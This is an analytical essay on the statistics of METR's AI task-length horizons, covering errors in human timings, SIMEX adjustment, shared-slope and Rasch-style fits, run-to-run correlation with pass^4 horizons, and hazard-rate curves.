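The errors in METR's task times are large enough to matter. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, which is somewhat closer than researchers' estimates. Averaging several attempts reduces the error. But according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the TH1.1 tasks have no usable timings and rely on an expert's estimate. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be too long, because extreme values in noisy data are usually partly due to error. This probably inflates the 50% horizons of the best models, while tasks whose recorded times are too short lower 80% horizons.

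As a simple check, Barry capped every task's length at eight hours. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%, but some stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths cannot be the main reason for the long horizons.

A second approach, called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), estimates the effect of errors in the recorded times by adding more, since the existing errors can't be removed. Barry multiplied the times by random factors whose variance was λ times that of the existing errors. For each value of λ, Barry created 200 altered datasets and refitted the curves. The horizons changed roughly in proportion to e^(bλ), where b is a constant estimated from these simulations. Setting λ to −1, which corresponds to subtracting the existing errors, gives an estimate of the horizon with perfect human times.

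The table shows the effect on Opus 4.6. Most of the unadjusted figures are approximate because they are calculated from the adjusted horizons and the percentage changes in the note.

| Fit | 50%, unadjusted | 50%, adjusted | 80%, unadjusted | 80%, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic with ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
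| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |
| Shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |

After the adjustment, the 50% horizons differ by at most about an hour, down from more than three and a half hours. Much of the disagreement between these methods may therefore come from errors in the human times.

The adjusted figures are very uncertain because they extrapolate from data with more noise to data with none. When Barry added as much noise as the data already contained, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ranged from unchanged to 150% longer across individual simulations. The note suggests a reduction of about 30% in the best models' 50% horizons but doesn't rule out anything from zero to 60%. For 80% horizons, it suggests an increase of about 20%, with a plausible range from zero to 50%.

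SIMEX also assumes that the errors are random, and correcting a systematic error could raise horizons instead of lowering them. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, enough to offset half or more of the SIMEX reduction for Opus 4.6.

### Whether the confidence intervals cover these errors

Barry replies that reasonable methods generally leave the horizons inside METR's published confidence intervals, and that the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Opus 4.6's interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours, contains every 50% horizon in the table, but it is so wide that it would contain almost any plausible answer. Even so, combining three reasonable changes (using only private tasks, adding a reliability ceiling and applying the SIMEX adjustment) gives a 50% horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes, just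 below the lower limit.

METR fits the same type of curve to every resample, so the interval reflects chance variation in the choice of tasks but not any error from the curve itself. More tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval without removing a bias that pushes 50% horizons up and 80% horizons down.

The reply does not hold for some weaker models. Nguyen and Fithian fitted more flexible curves to six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new 50% horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

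An error of a factor of 1.5 is minor for a trend in which horizons grow from seconds to hours, but reversals in rank usually depend on smaller differences. Codex-Max's 80% horizon was originally 19% longer than Opus 4.5's, and o3's was 40% longer than Grok 4's. The choice of curve can change an 80% horizon by more than either of these leads.

### Reading the slope as reliability

Opus 4.6's slope varies greatly with the treatment of its results. The horizons above imply these values for a logistic fit:

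| Treatment | Slope |
|---|---|
| METR's fit before the correction | 0.53 |
| Corrected fit | 0.60 |
| Private tasks only | 0.65 |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in human time | 0.77 |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in human time | 0.84 |
| Failures under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 0.92 |

The first five rows use the same model and the same recorded successes and failures, except that two omit the public tasks. Their slopes range from 0.53 to 0.84, which is wider than the original gap between Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max (0.58 to 0.85). Some of these treatments would change both models' slopes in the same direction, so comparing the slopes is safer than relying on either one alone. But the slopes won't shift by the same amount if the models have different failures on short tasks or different successes on long ones.

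A flat curve can come from careless failures on easy tasks, which is what people usually mean by unreliability. It can also come from unusual success on a few hard tasks or from errors in the human times, and β alone doesn't distinguish these causes. A large difference in slope that persists across several types of curve and after correction for timing errors would be reasonable evidence that one model's success depends less on task length than the other's. It still wouldn't give the failure rate on easy tasks, let alone a 99% horizon. For example, the altered Opus 4.6 in Barry's test never fails a task shorter than 15 minutes, yet its fitted curve implies that it fails about one in 40 ten-minute tasks.

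## Twenty-six models refitted with one shared slope

The AI models' true success curves might all have the same slope, and the fitted slopes might differ only because of which tasks each model happened to pass or fail. In that case, no two true curves cross, and the ranking reversals between 50% and 80% are due to random error in the fitted slopes. The best evidence for this view comes from two studies that compared how well shared and separate slopes predict results left out of the fit.

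### Predicting results on unseen tasks

The regularisation error led Barry to the shared slope. Pulling every slope towards zero had little justification, but pulling each one towards the average of all models could make sense. The strength of this pull can range from zero, which leaves each AI model with its own slope, to unlimited, which gives them all the same one. Barry judged each strength by how well the fit predicted held-out task families.

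The predictions kept improving as the models' slopes were pulled more strongly toward a common value, so Barry gave all the models one slope. This version did best in the note's comparison of curves. Barry took this to mean that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than it is worth. The shared-slope horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a common slope of 0.84, which makes every model's 50% horizon 5.2 times its 80% horizon.

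In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on the 228 tasks of TH1.1, with 26 AI models up to Claude Mythos. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. This is a slightly harder test for the shared slope than Barry's, because it leaves out each family for all models at once. Barry left out one model's attempts at a family, so the other models' attempts at the same tasks still influenced the shared slope.

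They graded the predictions on 12 measures: four scores, each calculated with three ways of weighting the tasks. The log score penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result. The other two scores evaluate the horizons themselves, at success thresholds near 50% and near 80%, based on failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. The weightings are equal weight for every task, equal weight for every task family, and METR's compromise between the two.

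The shared slope scored better than separate slopes on 11 of the 12 measures. The exception was the score for 50% horizons with every task counted equally. The shared slope did better on all three measures of 80% horizons, which matter most here. If AI models had clearly different slopes, ignoring the differences should have made the 80% horizons worse, because they depend on the slope as well as the midpoint.

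The 11 wins are weaker evidence than 11 independent wins would be, because all 12 measures evaluate the same predictions of the same runs. The size of the advantage is unknown because Nguyen and Fithian, who adopted the shared slope as their baseline, did not publish the scores for separate slopes.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian then tried to improve on the baseline with two new statistical fits, called Model 1 and Model 2. Both drop the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In Model 1, the log-odds that AI model j completes a task of human time t are

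log-odds = α_j − β·f(ln t)

where α_j is the AI model's ability and β is the shared slope. The function f converts human time into difficulty. It is a smooth curve that can bend but never falls, and it is the same for all 26 AI models. If f is a straight line, Model 1 reduces to the baseline.

Model 2 also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Each task i has a difficulty θ_i, which is the sum of f(ln t), a random amount for the task's family and another for the task itself. The log-odds of success on that task are α_j − β·θ_i. To get a success rate for a given human time, the fit averages over the difficulties that tasks of that length might have. It also allows repeated runs on the same task to agree more often than independent runs would.

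Both fits scored better than the baseline on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which were mainly models from the GPT-4 era. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes mainly from the pooled results.

The gain is concentrated there because f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. At every task length, an AI model with a 15-minute horizon succeeds only slightly more often than one with a 4-minute horizon.

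A flat stretch can also create false differences in slope. Suppose two AI models follow the same f, but one has its midpoint inside the stretch and the other at several hours. A straight line fitted to the first model's results has to span the whole flat stretch, so it tends to be flatter than the second model's line. The fitted lines then cross even though the true curves don't. This probably doesn't explain the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because both have midpoints of several hours and the stretch should affect their fits similarly. The baseline, Model 1 and Model 2 give nearly the same curves for the strongest AI models.

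Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published 50% horizons with the abilities α_j from Model 2. After rescaling, the two were almost identical for the leading AI models, with an R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect match). METR's horizons matched these abilities more closely than they matched Model 2's own horizons, probably because a logistic fit uses an AI model's results on every task, so local bends in f have little effect on its estimate. METR's 50% ranking is therefore close to a ranking by overall ability on the task set, even where the horizons in minutes are misleading.

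### Why the reversals disappear

In the baseline and in Model 1, the log-odds of any two AI models differ by a constant, α_j − α_k, so their curves cannot cross and their ranking is the same at every threshold. In Model 2, the difference is constant across individual tasks, so the more able AI model does better on every task of a given length and therefore on average.

These fits would remove a reversal even if it were real. For example, the true curves of the invented models A and B, which have slopes of 0.6 and 1, cross at a success rate of 74%. Even with a million runs from each, a shared-slope fit would put the same model ahead at 50%, 80% and 99%. The disappearance of the reversals is therefore not evidence against them. The only evidence against them is the better predictions on held-out tasks, which concern all 26 AI models together.

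### Rasch's case against crossing curves

Statisticians who design exams have long disagreed about whether to allow curves to cross. In 1960, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model in which the log-odds of a correct answer are the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. *New ITEM response models* (2019) derives this model from a more general formula by giving all questions the same slope and ruling out lucky guesses. Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2 is a version of Rasch's model.

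Rasch wanted "more able" to mean having a better chance on every question, and "harder" to mean that everyone has a worse chance. In his model, the difference between two people's log-odds of answering a question correctly equals the difference between their abilities, whichever question it is. An examiner can therefore compare them without worrying that different questions would reverse their order. If their curves of success against difficulty cross, each person has the better chance on some questions, so neither is more able in Rasch's sense.

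The main alternative gives each question its own slope. *Asymptotic Standard Errors for Reliability Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2025) traces this two-parameter model to Birnbaum in 1968. Under this model, which of two questions is harder can depend on who is answering. Suppose two questions have the same difficulty parameter but slopes of 2 and 0.5. Someone two units below that difficulty has a 2% chance of answering the first correctly and a 27% chance on the second. For someone two units above it, the chances are 98% and 73%, so the first question is harder for the weaker person and easier for the stronger one.

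Some researchers who test language models also give each question its own slope, as in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). These slopes keep the ranking of test-takers the same at every required success rate. METR instead gives each AI model its own slope, so two models can swap places as the required rate changes, and "more able" no longer has a single meaning. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, lists slopes for models among METR's non-standard choices and refits the data with a slope for each task, which again rules out reversals. Barry considered slopes for tasks a reasonable change but did not try them.

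The choice matters when people are tested on different questions, or models on different tasks. Under the usual methods, once an examiner knows the properties of each question, a subset of the questions is enough to estimate someone's ability. *Item Response Theory* (2021) describes this feature as important. If AI models' curves cross, the model that comes first on a subset of easy tasks may not come first on a subset of hard ones. That would be a nuisance for someone who wants one measure of progress, but it would help someone choose a model for easy, routine work.

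Rasch's requirement is a standard for good measurement, and AI models may not meet it, in part because they have more than one ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* warns that two test items may share some factor besides general ability, so that success on one predicts success on the other even after accounting for general ability. On METR's tasks, skill at capture-the-flag exercises could be such a factor, and the curve of a model that lacks it could dip at two to four hours and cross another model's curve. The crossing would be real on METR's task set but could vanish on a set with different subjects.

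### Equal slopes or too few tasks

A shared slope can predict better than separate slopes even if the true slopes differ. Suppose the true slopes vary around their average with a standard deviation of τ, and METR's estimate of each slope has a standard error of s. Using each AI model's own estimate gives an average squared error of s². Using the average slope for every model gives τ², if the average is known accurately. The shared slope therefore has the smaller error whenever τ is smaller than s.

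Barry's finding about the strength of the pull is harder to explain this way. If the slopes differ, the most accurate estimate lies between the model's own slope and the average, with a weight of τ²/(τ² + s²) on the model's own. A partial pull should then do better than a complete one, but Barry found no such optimum. The advantage of a partial pull may have been too small to detect. If τ is half of s, the average squared error is s² with separate slopes, 0.25s² with a shared slope, and 0.20s² with the best partial pull. A test on about 80 task families could easily detect the improvement from sharing a slope but miss the small further improvement from a partial pull.

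When Barry fitted a separate flexible curve to each AI model, the predictions were worse than with straight lines that shared a slope. Nguyen and Fithian used a similar curve but shared it among all the models, and the predictions improved. The bend between 2 and 30 minutes was real, but no single model's results were enough to estimate it reliably. Real differences in slope between models could go undetected for the same reason, and pooling the results wouldn't reveal them, because pooling only helps to estimate what the models have in common.

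A rough calculation of s gives a standard error of about 0.14 for the slope of an AI model with Opus 4.5's midpoint of 5 hours 20 minutes. It assumes a true slope of 0.84 and 228 tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours. It also treats each task as one independent pass or fail, since repeated runs of a task mostly give the same result. Tasks within a family resemble each other, so the true standard error is probably higher. Counting only the 79 families as independent gives 0.24.

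On TH1.1, the slopes of Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max differ by 0.11. Some of the error cancels because both models attempted the same tasks, but chance could still easily produce a gap this size. The data are also compatible with a true gap of 0.2 or more, so they don't show that the slopes are nearly equal either.

The spread of slopes across models is also ambiguous. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* listed the ratios of 50% to 80% horizons for 12 OpenAI models on TH1.0. The slopes implied by these ratios have a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and estimation error alone could produce that much spread. Opus 4.5's first slope, 0.58, was nearly three of these standard deviations below the mean. That is less surprising because the model was singled out as the most extreme METR had measured. Its slope on TH1.1 was 0.68, closer to the others.

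An average over 26 AI models could also hide one or two real exceptions. If 24 models had the same slope and two had flatter curves, a shared slope would probably still predict best overall. Nguyen and Fithian publish results for each AI model, but these compare Models 1 and 2 with the baseline. Comparing shared and separate slopes for each AI model would show whether the shared slope also predicts better for the Claude models.

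### Testing the slopes directly

None of these three analyses (Barry's, Moss's, and Nguyen and Fithian's) directly tests whether the slopes are equal. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* comes closest, by fitting a trend to METR's slopes by release date. Newer models tended to have flatter curves. Among OpenAI's models after GPT-3, a trend that strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Across all companies, the trend was statistically significant only after Opus 4.5 was added.

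The author calls the trend noisy and prefers not to extrapolate it. The slopes appear to predate March 2026, when METR removed the penalty that had flattened every curve. The test could also miss real differences, because slopes can vary between companies without changing steadily over time.

METR's public results would allow a better test. A statistician could randomly split the task families into two halves, estimate every AI model's slope on each half, and repeat the process many times. If the models really differ in slope, those with flat curves on one half should tend to have flat curves on the other. If the differences are noise, the two sets of estimates should be unrelated. The test should use Nguyen and Fithian's f in place of the logarithm of human time, because the flat stretch can otherwise create consistent differences in slope between weak and strong models.

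Another approach would let the slopes vary around a common average and estimate the size of that variation, τ, and its uncertainty. An estimate of τ close to zero with a narrow interval would support equal slopes, while a wide interval would show that the data are insufficient to tell whether the slopes are equal. Moss suggests such a fit, with slopes that vary by both AI model and task, but doubts that it would change the overall results and did not try it.

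Small differences in slope would take far more data to detect. Under the assumptions of the rough calculation, and with independent errors for the two models, about 3,000 independent tasks would be needed for a slope difference of 0.11 to be twice its standard error. Fewer would be needed if the errors partly cancelled, but still many more than 228.

The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. Tasks that an AI model completes half the time contribute almost nothing to the estimate of its slope, because changing the slope pivots the curve around that point. For a logistic curve, the most informative tasks have a success rate of about 92% or 8%. With a slope of 0.84, Opus 4.5 would reach those rates on tasks of about 18 minutes and 93 hours. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and 18 minutes is in the middle of the flat stretch, where human time is a poor guide to difficulty.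 The far longer tasks in TH2 should help with the lack of long tasks, but short tasks still need a better measure of difficulty.

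## GPT-5 and what an 80% success rate means across repeated runs

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model. An 80% success rate on half-hour tasks could come from a model that always completes the same four-fifths of them and never completes the rest, or from one that has an 80% chance of completing each task on any attempt. A success curve shows only the average over tasks of the same length, so it would look the same for both models.

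Repeated attempts can. Over four runs of each task, the two models score as follows:

| Model | One run | pass^4 (all succeed) | pass@4 (at least one succeeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic | 80% | 0.8⁴ = 41% | 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8% |

The two models tie on a single attempt, but the consistent one scores higher on pass^4, which requires all four attempts to succeed, and the erratic one scores higher on pass@4, which requires at least one success in four. Retrying a failed task doesn't help with the consistent model but usually works with the erratic one.

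Most real models fall somewhere in between. If p is a model's success rate on an individual task and m is the average of p over all tasks of the same length, the chance that two independent runs of a randomly chosen task both succeed is

pass^2 = m² + variance of p

The more p varies from task to task, the more often runs of the same task agree. Dividing the variance of p by m(1 − m) gives the correlation between two runs of the same task, which is 0 for the erratic model and 1 for the consistent one. The next table shows how four-run results depend on this correlation when m is 80% and p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2 also uses this family for repeated runs.

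| Correlation between runs | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 88% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |

### GPT-5 on two-hour tasks

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong, noted that METR's first estimates for GPT-5 were a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The 50% figure could mean that GPT-5 consistently completes half of the tasks of that length or that it has an even chance on each one. METR says the truth is in between. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

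Differences in task length explain little of this split. GPT-5's two horizons imply a slope of about 0.81, so its fitted success rate falls only from 58% at 90 minutes to 44% at three hours. Six runs, METR's usual number, all had the same result on about two-thirds of the tasks in this range. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, that would happen on only 3% of them.

A correlation of about 0.7 between runs reproduces these thirds in the beta calculation. If runs of 25-minute tasks were equally correlated, GPT-5 would complete about 71% of those tasks in four out of four runs. That is much closer to the consistent model's 80% than to the erratic model's 41%.

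Six successes out of six don't prove that GPT-5 would always complete a task. A model with a 90% success rate on a task has a 53% chance of passing six times in a row. GPT-5 would probably fail some of the tasks in the "always" group if it ran them more times, which matters to anyone who needs 99% reliability.

The correlation between runs also limits how much METR learns from repeating a task. With a correlation of 0.7, six runs of one task give about as much information about GPT-5's average success on tasks of that length as 1.3 runs on separate tasks. Adding tasks therefore improves a horizon estimate much more than repeating the same ones.

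### Unanimous runs in METR's data

GPT-5 is typical in this respect. Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs by AI model and task, and found that every run had the same result in 83% of the groups. Their shared-slope baseline predicts about 60% if human time alone determines the chance of success and the runs are independent.

The baseline already predicts that many sets of runs will have uniform results, because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given model. At a 95% success rate, for example, six independent runs all succeed 74% of the time. The part the baseline doesn't explain is clearer in the sets with mixed results, which it predicts will be about 40% of the total but were only 17%.

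Differences between tasks can explain the extra agreement. Some tasks are harder for every AI model than others of the same length, and some suit one model better than another. Runs could also agree for reasons unrelated to the task, for example if METR launches several together and a server fault spoils all of them.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* tests for such links by grouping runs into batches by starting time. Within each task, it compares pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches, since a shared fault would make same-batch pairs agree more often. The estimated extra correlation was −0.04 on TH1.1 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.09) and 0.01 on TH1.0 (−0.11 to 0.12).

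The test is weak. In simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation at most 13% of the time. It also can't distinguish a fault that affects every batch, such as a missing file, from a very hard task. But the results give no sign that batch effects are large, so most of the agreement probably comes from differences among tasks.

### Typical tasks and average tasks

Jonas Moss's reanalysis of METR's data, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates the size of these differences. Like Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2, Moss's statistical model gives each task a random difficulty beyond what the time humans take would predict. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as difficult for AI models as a typical task 4.7 times longer. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23. A ten-minute task could therefore be as hard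 as a typical task of 47 minutes, or even of nearly four hours.

With differences this large, "80% horizon" can mean two things. The typical horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The average horizon, which Moss calls marginal, is the length at which a model succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length.

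At an 80% threshold, the average horizon is shorter than the typical one because success rates on easier tasks can't rise far enough above 80% to offset the lower rates on harder tasks. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task, and one-hour tasks are split equally among easier, typical and harder ones. If the log-odds of success are 2.5 higher on the easier tasks and 2.5 lower on the harder ones, the model succeeds on 98% of the easier tasks and 25% of the harder ones. Its average across all three groups is 68%, so its typical 80% horizon is one hour but its average 80% horizon is shorter. With a 50% chance on the typical task, the other two rates would be 92% and 8%, and the average would still be 50%, so both definitions give the same horizon at a 50% threshold.

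Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and an average 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes. METR's published figure was 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR reports the typical horizon and so overstates what models can do at an 80% success rate by roughly an order of magnitude. Moss later added GPT-5.2, the rest of the TH1.1 data, and success curves for both definitions to the post, and kept the order-of-magnitude claim in the summary.

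A METR researcher objected in the comments that METR's method produces something closer to the average horizon. The logistic fit includes every run on every task, so the results at one hour already mix easy one-hour tasks with hard ones. METR never estimates which tasks are typical for their length, so it cannot calculate a typical horizon. Moss conceded that METR's figure was not the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the average one, because the standard way to calculate an average horizon is to average explicitly over the random part of difficulty.

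The objection is mostly right. A statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty has to average over those difficulties to get a success rate for a given length. METR's model has no task difficulties and fits the pooled results directly, so variation among tasks flattens its curve. The fit can still miss the true average if that average doesn't follow a logistic curve, as happens between 2 and 30 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon by the average success rate over tasks of a given length and treat METR's logistic curve as one way to estimate it.

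Estimates of the average 80% horizon still differ widely. The METR researcher read Moss's estimates for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5 as about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes on average, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, also using the average definition, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the leading models.

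The statistician suspected that Moss's model had mistaken errors in the human times for differences in difficulty. Moss used all the recorded times, including researchers' estimates, and treated them as exact. The statistician measured the variation in difficulty separately for tasks that METR had timed people on, and used only that figure to calculate the horizons. Moss also expected the gap between the two definitions to shrink if the model allowed for uncertainty in the human times.

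Barry's figures suggest that timing errors could account for about half of the variance that Moss attributes to difficulty on tasks with estimated times, if 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. For a task timed from two successful attempts, the share would be about 15%. Timing errors are therefore a substantial part of the apparent variation, but probably not most of it.

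Other analyses don't support an average 80% horizon as short as five minutes for Opus 4.5. Gulyas's isotonic fit, which also pools easy and hard tasks of similar length, put it at 1.5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2 averages over task difficulties as Moss recommends, but its curves for the strongest models are close to the baseline's. Unlike Moss's model, Model 2 lets the spread of difficulties change with task length. Moss noticed a cluster of unexpectedly easy tasks among the very shortest ones, and using a single spread for all lengths could carry that irregularity over to longer tasks. Typical and average horizons do differ, but METR's 80% figures probably aren't ten times too long.

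Both definitions give the same model ranking in Moss's analysis, where the more able model is more likely to succeed on every task.

### The horizon for four successes

The runs can also show how much shorter a model's horizon becomes if it has to succeed several times on the same task. For four runs, the measure is pass^4, the probability that all four succeed. When runs are few, raising the observed success rate to the fourth power tends to overestimate pass^4. If five of six runs succeed, this method gives 48%, but only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four runs contain no failure, so the unbiased estimate is 33%. Averaging the unbiased estimates over many tasks gives a pass^4 curve, which falls as tasks get longer, just as the ordinary success curve does.

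In *The reliability gap*, a preprint of October 2026, Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría fitted curves to METR's data for pass^4, the chance that four runs all succeed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports that the human time at which this chance is 50% was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on TH1.0, and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1. Dividing GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by 2.33 would give about 59 minutes.

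For perfectly consistent models, the two horizons would be equal. For completely erratic models with the shared slope of 0.84 from Barry's fit, the four-run horizon would be 7.3 times shorter, because a single run would need an 84% chance of success to give four successes half the time. The measured reduction is between these extremes. With that reduction, a model with the same slope succeeds on about 67% of single runs at its four-run horizon. If the runs were independent and the tasks equally hard, all four would succeed only 20% of the time instead of 50%.

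The four-run horizon is also longer than the 80% horizon, which is 5.2 times shorter than the 50% horizon at the same slope. So an 80% threshold on one run is stricter, on average, than a 50% threshold on four runs.

Whether models change places on the four-run measure depends on how much each model's horizon shrinks, which an average reduction doesn't show. If every model's horizon shrank by the same factor, the order would stay the same. On TH1.1, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 1.35 times as long as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. The two would swap places if, for example, Codex-Max's horizon shrank by a factor of 2 and Opus 4.5's by a factor of more than 2.7.

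*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, which uses the same runs mainly to study how agents fail during a task, gives some indication of how the reduction varies. For each model, it estimates a number θ such that requiring four successes divides the model's horizon by 4^θ. Across the 20 models it analysed on TH1.1, the median θ was 0.66, which divides the horizon by 2.5. For the ten with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the median was 0.52, which divides it by 2.0.

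Requiring four successes would then increase the strongest models' lead over weaker ones, not reverse it. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, because the pattern could come from where the tasks lie on each model's curve. Strong models have long horizons, and METR has few tasks near or above those lengths. The medians also don't rule out reversals between two strong models with similar horizons.

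### Two causes of a flat slope

Like errors in the human times, task heterogeneity can flatten a success curve even if a model's results never vary from run to run. If difficulties vary as much as Moss estimates, a model that always completes tasks below a certain difficulty and never completes harder ones would have an 80% horizon about 3.7 times shorter than its 50% horizon. This corresponds to a slope of about 1.06, not much steeper than the shared slope of 0.84.

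A flat slope can therefore mean that a model is erratic on the same task, or that the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to whether the model can do it. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks suggest that the second explanation matters more for that model, although the third of tasks with mixed results shows that chance also affects its success. If uneven strengths cause a flat slope, the slope would depend heavily on which tasks are chosen, whereas an erratic model's curve would probably stay flat on any set.

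When two models' curves have different slopes, counting how often each model's repeated runs on a task all succeed or all fail could help explain why. If Opus 4.5's curve is flatter than Codex-Max's because Opus 4.5 is more erratic, then on groups of tasks where the two have the same average success rate, its repeated runs should disagree more often than Codex-Max's. If the curve is flatter because Opus 4.5's strengths are more uneven, its runs should agree more often.

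The same comparison would show whether Opus 4.5 fails the same few 15-second tasks every time or occasionally fails any of them. In the first case, a user can find out which tasks it fails and give them to another model. In the second, the user has to check every result.

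## Whether the slope shows how agents fail during a task

A success curve shows how often a model completes tasks of different lengths, not when during a task its failures occur. If a model completes 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks, that does not necessarily mean that a quarter of the runs that get through the first hour fail in the second. Similarly, a flat curve like Claude Opus 4.5's may not mean that the agent makes its mistakes early and usually finishes once it is past them, and a steep curve may not mean that an agent's mistakes accumulate.

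The hazard is the rate at which an agent fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed already. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live and machine parts last. Time is measured by how long a person would take, so the hazard at 30 minutes is the hazard at the point in the task that a person would reach after half an hour.

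### A constant hazard

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent's hazard is constant. A long task may be a chain of short ones, any of which can end the attempt. An agent with a probability r of getting through one minute of work then has a probability r^t of getting through t minutes. Written in terms of the 50% horizon h, this is

p = (1/2)^(t/h)

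so h is a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Setting p equal to a threshold q and taking logarithms gives the horizon at that threshold:

t = h·(ln q / ln 0.5)

For q = 0.8 the bracket is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. As a check, if three stretches of work each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 51%.

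If Ord's proposal were right, agents would differ only in h. Their curves would all have the same shape, so the agent that leads at 50% would lead at every threshold.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant hazard predicts that they would be 3.1 times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's comparison, the ratio was four, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Exponential curves also seemed to fit METR's plots about as well as logistic ones, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord did not test this formally and asked others to do so.

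Later models are further from the constant-hazard prediction. With a constant hazard, Opus 4.5's original 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the predicted 80% horizon would be 52 minutes, but the measured one was 32.

### Hazards that seem to fall

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task:

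p = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The number s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard. The hazard falls over time if κ is below 1, as it does for new machines whose faulty parts break early, and rises if κ is above 1, as it does with ageing. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models. Each time the elapsed human time doubles, the hazard falls by 24% with a κ of 0.6 and by 35% with a κ of 0.37.

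These values match the gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons. Under a Weibull curve, the 80% horizon is 0.322^(1/κ) times the 50% horizon. METR's 50% horizons are four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, which corresponds to κ between 0.82 and 0.63.

The fits changed Ord's mind. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) concludes that agents probably have no half-life and that their hazards decline. Ord was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

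Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a low, human-like κ because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon was ordinary. The estimate was instead similar to other models', which Ord suspected was due to noise. The Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's.

### The same curve from constant hazards

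Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, which the last section used for its analysis of repeated runs, is mainly an objection to this conclusion. The points on a success curve come from different tasks, and some tasks are much harder per minute than others. Suppose that an agent has a constant hazard on every task. On half the tasks of each length, its half-life is 30 minutes, and on the other half it is eight hours. Its success rates would be:

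| Human time | Harder tasks | Easier tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% |

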